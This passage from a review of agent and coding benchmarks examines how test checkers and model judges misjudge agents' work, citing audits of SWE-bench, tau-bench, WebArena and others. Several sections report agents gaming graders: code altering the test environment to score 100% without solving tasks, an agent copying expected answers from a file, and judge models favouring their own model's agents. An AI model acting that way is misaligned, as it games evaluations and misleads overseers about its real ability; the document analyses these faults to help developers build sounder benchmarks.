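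OpenAI arrived at the 61.1% cautiously, by using the most severe of three developers' ratings for each task, so one developer's concern was enough to flag it. If each developer had independently flagged 27% of tasks, 61% would have received at least one flag. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach probably removed some good tasks. It discarded 68.3% of tasks overall and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

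These percentages are shares of tasks, so they aren't comparable with the false-rejection rates for web agents. A flawed test may accept most correct solutions or reject nearly all of them.

#### OpenAI's audit of the screened tasks

Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many unfair tests remained after the screening. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

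The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too narrow. The issue asked for diagrams to include type information. The developer who originally solved it wrote a function called "get_annotation". The tests import this function by name, so a solution without it fails.

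A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too broad. The original developer fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Unfair tests cause failures, so they were bound to be more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. The audit identified about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

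But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the answers in training. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. An unfair test can therefore pass a model that memorised the original solution and fail one that solves the problem independently. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of the flawed tests and this exposure to the answers.

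#### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead use SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed problems in 200 of these, and a separate group of engineers confirmed them in 249.

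Some of these tasks have tests that are too weak, so they accept incomplete solutions rather than reject correct ones. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Other tasks have tests that are obviously too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in a task from the OpenLibrary project, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

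OpenAI says programmers wrote the strict tests to confirm that one particular change worked, often after a long discussion with colleagues. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other solution someone might write later.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Scientific tasks have similar problems. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for inconsistencies in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts helped review. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects. One task requires a ranked list of drugs written in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure. But the checker searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

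Not every checker shows this weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench by adding harmless steps, such as an extra look-up, to correct solutions. None of the checks rejected the result. This is a fairly easy test, since a look-up doesn't change the database that the checker compares. It doesn't show whether the checks would reject a different but equally acceptable final state.

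Zhang and colleagues also had a language model read the checkers for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and report possible faults. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. Of these, 29 would make a checker too strict and 91 would make one too lenient. One of the strict checkers gave no credit for standard commands in SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters. The researchers confirmed only 36 faults by running an example, and these counts don't show how often real attempts trigger the faults. Still, checkers that accept bad work look like the more common problem on this benchmark.

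## How often do rule-based verifiers accept wrong work?

The rules that Lù and colleagues tested on web tasks accepted only about 4% of the failed attempts, but these wrongly accepted attempts made up 16% of those the rules accepted. Both figures vary widely between benchmarks, depending on what each checker doesn't check.

### Checkers that miss the most important number

Shi and colleagues at Scale AI tested checkers by putting errors into good work. Coding models had written 603 checkers for the company's tasks, and every checker gave full marks to its reference answer. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 office tasks, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by 0.4% to 10.7%.

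Those 13 checkers did detect the wrong number, but weighted averaging hid how serious it was. Suppose a checker for a financial memo has 20 criteria with equal weights. One criterion is that the headline figure is right, and the others cover things like the file name, the headings and the table layout. A memo with the wrong headline figure and no other faults loses only that criterion's share of the total weight:

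score = 1 − (weight of the failed criterion / total weight) = 1 − 1/20 = 95%

When there are more criteria, the same error lowers the score by less. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, so with equal weights each checkpoint would be worth less than 4% of the score. In Scale's test, the lowest score was about 89%, so a developer would have needed an unusually high pass mark to reject any of the documents.

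Shi and colleagues recommend "hard gates", which are criteria that an attempt must meet to pass at all. Partial scores can still give a model in training feedback on how close it came. OpenComputer's completion rate has the same effect as a hard gate because it requires every check to pass. A gate works only if some check detects the error, so it wouldn't have helped with the 25 checkers that gave full marks.

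Scale sells evaluation services and training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simple checkers are inadequate. The test used model-written checkers on tasks from Scale's own training data, so it doesn't give a failure rate for hand-written checkers.

Published benchmarks have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues audited one called Agents' Last Exam. In one task, the agent has to assign transactions to customers. The checker compares five totals but not the individual assignments, so an agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a task on patient survival, the checker searches the agent's script for five text patterns without running it, and it passes a solution with random survival times. The researchers confirmed 36 faults across 27 of the 82 tasks, counting checks that were too strict as well as those that were too lenient.

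### Passing with little or no work

Some checkers pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

A rule-based verifier can pass an agent that did no work, because some customers ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, recognise that the policy doesn't allow the change and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the expected database is the same as the initial one. An agent that never looks anything up also leaves the database unchanged. If the task doesn't require any particular fact in the agent's messages, the database and message checks both succeed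 and the attempt passes.

Zhang and colleagues found that in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks still give full marks to an agent that does nothing. Shi and colleagues report that on office tasks with weak checks, an agent could submit a blank template or the unedited original file and still score over 80%.

A benchmark's developers can easily find this fault by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score beside the others. Readers would then have known that a score of 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks wasn't evidence of any ability to handle airline requests. To fix the tasks, the developers would need to check for something that only a proper refusal produces, such as an explanation that the ticket is non-refundable.

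Zhu and colleagues turned lessons like this into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use benchmarks. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them check results. In WebArena, one of the seven, faults in text matching inflated agents' performance by 5.2%. If a checker only searches for the expected text, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer, or even by writing that the expected answer is wrong. WebArena's rules also reject much correct work, so the same kind of check can be both too strict and too lenient.

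In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark runs the agent's code and a correct program on random inputs and compares the results. Zhu and colleagues found that poor coverage of possible inputs raised the share of apparently correct programs by 31 percentage points. Their checklist calls for inputs that make a difference to the output. For example, a common function in neural networks changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A test that uses only negative numbers would accept a program that always returns zero.

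The checklist can help when developers use it early. Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### Tests that are too weak

A coding benchmark can accept code that passes its tests but doesn't fix the problem. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task is to make a curve-fitting function work when some data is missing. The benchmark's test removes values from both the x and y data. One agent's code dropped the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length. It passed the test, but it fails when only the x data has a gap, which the function should handle.

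To find tasks with inadequate tests, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench. They ran each new test on the original developer's solution and on agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened, and in 23 of the 300 tasks in a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite.

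They also found faults in the code that reads the test results. SWE-bench runs the tests, saves the output as text and searches that text for the name of each test. If a name and its result were on different lines, the code could record the wrong name. More than half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had errors in their lists of required tests.

After correcting both problems, Yu and colleagues identified 345 wrong solutions that the two leaderboards had counted as correct. The corrections changed the ranking of 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified entries. For example, an Amazon agent that had been alone in first place was now tied with the agent that had been second. On the 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 solutions that had passed, or 15.7%. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the other 474 tasks were not known to have inadequate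 tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimated the error rate for all of SWE-bench Verified, using solutions by three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developer changed while solving the issue, so it can miss code that a solution breaks elsewhere in the project. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the previously passing solutions failed.

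They then used a language model to write tests that an agent's solution would pass and the developer's would fail, or the reverse. These tests showed that 29.6% of the solutions that had already passed behaved differently from the developer's. A solution that behaves differently may still be correct, because the task may allow several behaviours. The researchers examined 77 of the differing solutions by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong.

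One example comes from the mathematics library SymPy. A user reported that creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off caused an error message about imaginary coordinates. The developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's code skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error message, but it also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

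Wang and colleagues estimate from these results that about 11% of the passing solutions were wrong, which raised the agents' reported success rates by about six percentage points. The true share could be higher, since the estimate includes only clear errors that a test exposed. Much stronger agents have since replaced the ones studied.

Reviewers can disagree about how common weak tests are. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, researchers and AI agents judged that 4.1% of tasks had weak tests, less than half the engineers' estimate.

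### Solutions with one part missing or wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested several benchmarks' official checkers on attempts they had deliberately made wrong. For τ²-bench, they took each task's correct actions and left out one step or slightly changed one value. For DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, they removed one block from the developer's code change. For Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a command line, and for a related set of scientific tasks, they cut the solution short or damaged one of its output files.

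| Benchmark | Tasks whose checker accepted at least one wrong version |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 33 of 122 (27%) |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 (34%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 3 of 39 (8%) |

The τ²-bench row leaves out the 24 tasks in which the correct actions don't change the database. On the 33 tasks with a weakness, the checker rejected an average of 53% of the wrong versions, presumably because the others made no difference to the data it compares.

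DeepSWE's result is more surprising because its checks were written by hand to accept any code that does what the task asks. Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official checkers they examined. Some of the missing blocks may have had little effect that a user would notice, so not all 36 cases are equally serious.

These percentages count tasks with at least one known gap, which is a stricter measure than the share of wrong attempts that pass. Terminal-Bench's checks accepted 10 of the 99 wrong versions, and the scientific benchmark's checks accepted 5 of 105. The wrong versions were also artificial. Real agents may rarely make such mistakes, or may make ones that are harder to detect.

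### Would maintainers merge the code?

Programmers who maintain a project usually want more from a code change than passing tests. In *Research Update* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts at real programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests (proposed code changes) and found none that could be merged without further work.

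That was a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects themselves. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. The tasks came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation program Sphinx and the testing program pytest. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

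Maintainers vary in what they will accept, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, for example, its adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

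Not all of these rejections mean the tests were wrong. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and a good test suite should have caught those. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. The gap is therefore larger than the tests' error rate on whether the code works. But minor objections don't explain all of it, because METR found a similar gap when it counted as accepted every change that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being ready.

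The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments, and METR expects better instructions would solve many of the code quality problems. But METR also made the comparison easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally expect a change to include tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not describe current agents. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best at their release.

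### Tools that misreport what they did

A checker can also pass a failed action because the environment reports it as successful. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the descriptions of 34 tools that agents use in four benchmarks with what the tools' code does. It confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in how a benchmark grades its tasks.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent asks to add something to a record, the system checks the request's format and replies that it "executed successfully", but never changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper explains this deliberate simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader then treats the success message as evidence that the agent made the change.

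The 12 models tested had reported success rates between 0% and 71.33% on tasks that involve such changes. These scores measure how often a model sent the right request. They don't measure whether it could update a record, because no record changed. A model that checked its work by reading the record again would not find its change.

τ²-bench has a defect in a tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. According to the tool's description, the line must be active, but someone has disabled the code that checks this. When Bellibatlu and colleagues used the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

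To test whether the grader would detect a forbidden purchase, the researchers took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses the tool and added a step that suspends the line before the data purchase and another that restores it afterwards. The official grader gave full marks to all 1,120 attempts. After the researchers repaired the tool so that it no longer added data to a suspended line, the grader failed all 1,120. They designed these attempts to trigger the defect, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions trigger it. The experiment therefore proves that the grader can reward a forbidden purchase but doesn't show how often agents make one.

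Bellibatlu and colleagues give a rate for only one benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests agents' resistance to malicious instructions. At least 5 of its 25 tools that change something don't behave as described. One is supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears when the agent looks up that day. There may be more defects, because the researchers' method missed most of the faults they planted to test it. A faulty tool doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, since the task may not depend on the broken part.

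### Graders that an agent can alter

Zhang and colleagues report that a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. These benchmarks ran their tests in an environment that the agent, or the code it submitted, could modify, and the graders accepted the output as valid. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could also score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark based on freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

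The grader has to be separate from the agent, because an agent that can alter the results doesn't need to pass the tests, however good the tests are. Developers can run their own copy of the tests in a clean environment that the agent has never controlled, and record the results where the submitted code can't change them. They also need to keep the expected answers out of the agent's reach. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word, and the checker passed the result.

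Shi and colleagues advise developers to investigate separately whether an agent could exploit a checker and whether one did. A program built to exploit a benchmark can score 100% even if none of the models on the leaderboard cheated. Developers can find out whether a checker is exploitable by attacking it themselves. To find out whether an agent cheated, they have to read its trajectory, because copied reports can look exactly like honest ones.

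## Why is it so hard to write rules that are right?

Some verifier errors are plain mistakes. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) took 165 tasks from WebArena to make a smaller benchmark, WebArena-Lite, and had to amend 39 of them. One task asked which customer had completed the fifth most orders, and the answer key had the wrong name. Correcting the key fixes that error, but other errors come from what a verifier has to do and would remain even if every answer key were perfect.

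### One task, many valid solutions

An agent needs to find only one solution that works, but a verifier for the same task has to accept every solution that works and reject all the others, as Yin, Chen and colleagues point out in *VerifierBench* (2026). The verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a valid result, and a false acceptance when it accepts an invalid one. Someone who starts writing the rules from one example of success knows only one valid result and has to work out the rest.

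Yin and colleagues give the example of a verifier that a model wrote for a banking task in τ²-bench. The agent had to submit a card application and record why the customer was closing an account. The model gave the verifier a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions in the test used that query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had tried the verifier on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the query, so the mistake didn't show up.

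Rule writers can avoid part of this problem by describing what all valid results have in common instead of just one valid result. *Anchor* (2026) does this in ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in the software that companies use to manage purchasing and stock. In one task, the agent has to supply two customers as cheaply as possible. It can use either supplier, give the existing stock to either customer and place orders on any schedule that meets both deadlines. An optimisation program calculates the lowest possible cost in advance. The verifier tests whether the final records satisfy the constraints and match that cost, so many different sets of records can pass.

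*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) takes a similar approach to command-line tasks. Its checks query the running software, for example by testing whether a service answers a request, rather than looking for particular settings or commands. Any path, port or account name that a check relies on must also appear in the instructions. That requirement would have ruled out the pylint test that imports a function by a name the agent could not have known. More generally, Zhang and colleagues say that each check should use the weakest comparison that still separates correct solutions from wrong ones.

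It's harder to show that such verifiers accept everything they should. In ERP-Bench, the reference solution gets full marks on all 300 tasks and an agent that does nothing gets zero, but a verifier that accepted only the reference solution would produce the same results. In a better test, the verifiers in *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, accepted all 85 alternative solutions that the developers tried. But 80 of these came from tasks in which the agent chooses between two simulation programs, Abaqus and ANSYS. The developers already knew both choices were valid, whereas the solutions that verifiers wrongly reject are usually ones that nobody thought of.

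### Missing evidence and forbidden routes

A well-chosen property doesn't help if the program can't read the evidence for it. WebArena Verified's checks of network traffic keep working when a page's layout changes. But according to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, traffic can't show whether a page contains particular text, what the page looks like, or what data exists only inside the browser. Developers can cover these gaps by combining several kinds of evidence, but each extra check can introduce its own errors.

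The final state also doesn't show how the agent got there. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes how a team trained agents to operate computers, reports that even a good agent sometimes completes a task the wrong way or without consulting the user when it should have. The team therefore uses a separate verifier for what it calls critical points, the steps at which an agent should stop and ask. A model reads the request and the screenshots to decide whether the user had already supplied the necessary information.

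Rules that require a particular route can reject other valid solutions. ServiceNow's network checks can optionally test which page the browser came from. In one worked example, the agent has to open a certain product's page, and the check requires it to arrive from the search page. An agent that found the product through a category menu would fail, even though the task includes no instruction to search. A check like this makes sense only if the user or a policy requires that route.

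### Websites change, and each task needs its own check

A correct rule can become wrong when the software changes. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the OSWorld benchmark and found that it isn't stable over time and that about 10% of its tasks rely on live data. XLANG Lab, which made OSWorld, addressed more than 300 issues for a revised version, including changed websites, ambiguous tasks and fragile checks. Agents can also cause changes. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for browsers, desktops and phones, notes that changes left over from one WebArena task can affect the outcome of another.

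Benchmark developers can prevent most of this. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own copies of 31 websites, as Snorkel AI explains. For AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues left out search tasks about shopping and travel, where prices and links change quickly. Neither solution helps someone who has to verify an agent's work on a real shopping site.

Developers can at least make a broken verifier easy to notice. When a checker in *TimeWarp* crashes, it reports an error instead of giving the agent a score of zero. This doesn't help when a checker runs normally but reads a field whose meaning has changed.

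Each new task also needs new code, or at least new expected values. Authors save work by sharing code between tasks, but then one bug can affect many verdicts. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. One correction should fix all 35 tasks, whereas someone has to find wrong answer keys one at a time.

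### The arithmetic of strictness

Many verifiers run several checks and pass an attempt only if it passes all of them. Suppose a task has seven checks, about the average in OpenComputer, and each wrongly rejects 2% of valid work. If their errors are independent, the share of valid work that passes is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87

If a verifier requires seven checks to pass, and each correctly accepts valid work 98% of the time, it will reject about 13% of valid work, assuming the checks' errors are independent. The problem gets worse with more checks. *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints per task and requires all of them to pass. At the same error rate, 42% of valid work would fail. Hard tasks in ERP-Bench have an average of 123 checks, and a verifier that required all of them to pass would reject 92% of valid work. To keep that figure at 13%, each check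 could wrongly reject only about one valid attempt in 900.

Real errors are rarely independent. Seven checks could wrongly reject anywhere from 2% of valid work, if they all rejected the same attempts, to 14%, if no valid attempt failed more than one check. OpenComputer's errors seemed to cluster in the same tasks, so the true loss is probably somewhat lower than the multiplication suggests.

Passing any attempt that satisfies at least six of the seven checks reduces these losses. Averaging the checks and setting the pass mark at 85% has the same effect. But then an attempt with one real defect can also pass. The table assumes that one check always catches the defect and that each of the other six wrongly fails the attempt 2% of the time.

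| Requirement | Valid work rejected | Work with one defect accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All seven checks | 13% | 0% |
| At least six of seven | 0.8% | 89% |

If half the attempts are valid and half have one defect, every attempt that passes the strict verifier is valid. Under the looser requirement, only 53% of the attempts that pass are valid. Making the most important checks mandatory reduces the risk of accepting defective attempts, but whoever writes the rules has to know in advance which checks those are.

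Loosening each check separately causes a similar problem. The VisualAgentBench team replaced WebArena-Lite's exact matches with looser ones because agents answer in sentences. The Surfer 2 team, working with the full WebArena benchmark, was instead concerned that loose checks can pass wrong answers. It counted 176 tasks that use the looser must_include check and 45 that use exact matching, and replaced both with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

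A more informed rule can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. In ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an example checker converts "Jan" and "January" to the same form before comparing monthly order counts, so it accepts more correct answers without accepting any wrong counts. This works because the person who wrote the rule knows exactly which differences don't matter. That is much easier to know for the name of a month than for a summary or a design.

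### Rules and standards

Some criteria require judgment no matter how carefully someone writes the program. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but whether a conflict is material or a disclosure is adequate depends on the circumstances. A program that searched for the word "conflict" would approve any disclosure that contained it.

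Lawyers call the two kinds of criteria "rules" and "standards". A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

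Verifiers involve a similar trade-off. Most of the work of using a program is in writing it, while a model judge needs little preparation but has to read each attempt afresh. Kaplow also treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex. Adding detail to a verifier can bring it closer to what the user wants, but its author still has to foresee the relevant cases.

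Benchmark authors can also replace a standard with a rule by changing the task. One WebArena task asked for the main criticisms of a product. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that the revised task asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check that list exactly, but the list may not contain the main criticisms. The most useful criticism might be in a four-star review, and a one-star review might be titled "Terrible", which doesn't say what was wrong with the product. The verdict is therefore more reliable, but the task is less useful. Benchmark authors can accept that tradeoff, but a bank can't change a legal duty because it is hard to check.

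### Can models tell which criteria need judgment?

Someone has to decide which criteria to give to a program and which to a judge. Benchmark authors can do this by hand, but an agent in a regulated industry may have to follow thousands of requirements that its developer didn't write. Rhodes tested whether language models could sort requirements into these two groups.

The test used 832 conditions. Some were clear cases, and the others came from the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, a set of synthetic rules, and the rules for a deployed credit agent. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each labelled every condition as one that a fixed procedure could settle or one that needed judgment. Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa fell to between 0.20 and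 0.50.

The models also made different mistakes on the regulatory text. Llama classified 37% of the conditions that needed judgment as checkable by a program, while GPT-4o classified 74% of the checkable ones as needing judgment. On the credit agent's 73 conditions, all four models leaned towards classifying conditions as checkable. GPT-4o changed the most, misclassifying 71% of the conditions that needed judgment. This mistake is more dangerous than the reverse because the program produces an ordinary-looking pass on something nobody has assessed, whereas sending a simple date comparison to a judge only wastes a model call.

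The wording of the agent's rules may explain part of the difficulty. One rule prohibits the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so reading it doesn't prove that the customer agreed, even though the rule's wording can suggest that this check is enough.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory text but did not make them reliable. With the new instructions, all four models agreed on 71 conditions that had divided them before, and their answers were correct for 57.7% of these. Calling all 71 checkable would have been correct for 74.6%.

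#### COVER

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify", which tests the check itself instead of trusting a model's label:

1. Several models label a condition independently. COVER gives priority to conditions that they all call checkable.
2. A model writes a check, which consists of facts to extract from the agent's record and a fixed rule to apply to them.
3. COVER tests the check. The check must use information that the agent can't write, and it can't simply hand the original question back to a model. Its verdict must be able to change when a fact changes, and it must stay the same when the record is reworded.
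4. If the check passes these tests, COVER uses it from then on. Otherwise, a judge handles the condition.

An earlier version accepted a check if its verdicts agreed with those of a model judge. Rhodes abandoned this criterion because the judge can miss the same things as the models that labelled the condition, so their agreement doesn't prove that the condition is checkable.

COVER's results are modest. All four models classified 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions as checkable, but 7 of these needed judgment. COVER's tests admitted 20 conditions, of which 3 needed judgment. The share of wrong admissions fell only from 17% to 15%, while the number of conditions correctly assigned to a program fell from 34 to 17. The tests also don't show whether a check covers the whole requirement. For example, one of the agent's obligations has three clauses, but its check covered only one.

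The evidence about agent rules is thin. Rhodes is the only author, and the rules come from a single agent. Only 24 of the 73 conditions in those rules counted as needing judgment, and 20 of the 24 combined judgment with something a program could check. If those 20 counted as checkable, only 4 conditions would need judgment. COVER's final tests also used only 36 artificial records.

A model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the error rates there are less certain than the poor agreement between models, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. Rhodes also had a person classify 53 FINRA rules, and agreement between the models was again low (kappa of 0.34 to 0.48). On these rules, however, all the models too often said a judge was needed, so the earlier split between bold and cautious models did not recur. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4o and Llama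 3.1 and may classify such rules better.

### How much can repair achieve?

Developers can argue that faulty rules should be repaired rather than replaced with models. *WebArena Verified* is the most thorough attempt at such repair. Its team audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty checks. It replaced searches for matching text with comparisons suited to each type of data, and it checks the site's backend when a task changes something.

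The repairs removed some false acceptances. The original benchmark could pass an agent that opened the right page but never returned the requested information, while the revised version requires both. The team also reports about 11% fewer false rejections on its baseline agent. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave about 89 of every 100 false rejections, or a drop of 11 percentage points, which would be a considerably larger improvement. Either way, one agent's result doesn't show how much the repairs help agents that work differently.

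The revised version now also requires agents to return their answers in a structured format and state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. The instructions can specify the format, which makes this much fairer than a hidden test, and ServiceNow says modern models rarely struggle with it. Still, an agent that opened the right page but reported the wrong type of action would fail, even though a user who only wanted the page open wouldn't mind.

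A more recent audit of WebArena-Lite suggests how much an earlier round of repairs missed. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four set-ups, making 660 attempts. The official checker passed 192. Reviewers then examined the failures and found another 47 successes, so the checker had missed about 20% of the 239 successes. Some answers were correct but in the wrong format. In other cases, the checker missed a change the agent had made, or the agent got the right result but ended the attempt in a way the checker didn't accept. The reviewers didn't re-examine the passes, so the audit can't show how many of those were wrong.

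These errors could have misled a developer. In one set-up, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 seemed to reduce the agent's successes from 49 to 43. After the reviewers' corrections, the totals were 58 and 57, so almost all of the apparent decline came from the checker.

Repairing a verifier works best when the problem is a wrong answer key, a formatting difference or a page check that breaks when the layout changes. Repair can also make a verifier accept more solutions, but only those that someone has found or foreseen. Developers can add evidence about the steps the agent took if the software records them. For criteria that need judgment, WebArena Verified changed the task. Repair doesn't help with one-off requests, because it is rarely worth writing a check for them at all.

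## Can a language model judge success from the record of a run?

A language model can judge from the request and the record of the attempt whether an agent succeeded, even if nobody has written a check for the task. This makes it useful for live websites and one-off requests. In tests on web and phone tasks, the better model judges agree with people on roughly 80–90% of attempts. How well they do depends on which parts of the record they read, how they break down the task and which model they use.

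### Screenshots and a final answer

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple design that researchers still use. Its benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Booking. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable answer that could be written down in advance. The others are open-ended, have too many good answers to list, or depend on information that changes, such as flight prices.

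The WebVoyager evaluator makes one call to GPT-4V, a model that can read images, and gives it the task, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them. In one task, the agent has to find the iPad cover pickup location closest to a Los Angeles zip code, and it answers "Apple Tower Theatre". GPT-4V compares this answer with the screenshots, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict of success or failure.

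He et al. compared the judge with human labels on 300 tasks. The judge matched the labels on 75.3% of tasks when given only the last screenshot and on 85.3% when given all of them, and kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The agents could take at most 15 steps, so giving the judge the whole run was practical.

The judge's instructions can let false claims pass. The judge should trust a screenshot over an answer that contradicts it, but should accept anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. An agent that makes up a price can therefore pass if it never opened a page with the real one.

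The judges also seemed biased towards agents built on their own model. When He and colleagues used three models as both agents and judges, each judge gave its highest success rate to its own model's agent. Claude 3 Opus judged 61.6% of its own attempts successful, while the two GPT judges passed 52.8% and 55.4% of the same attempts.

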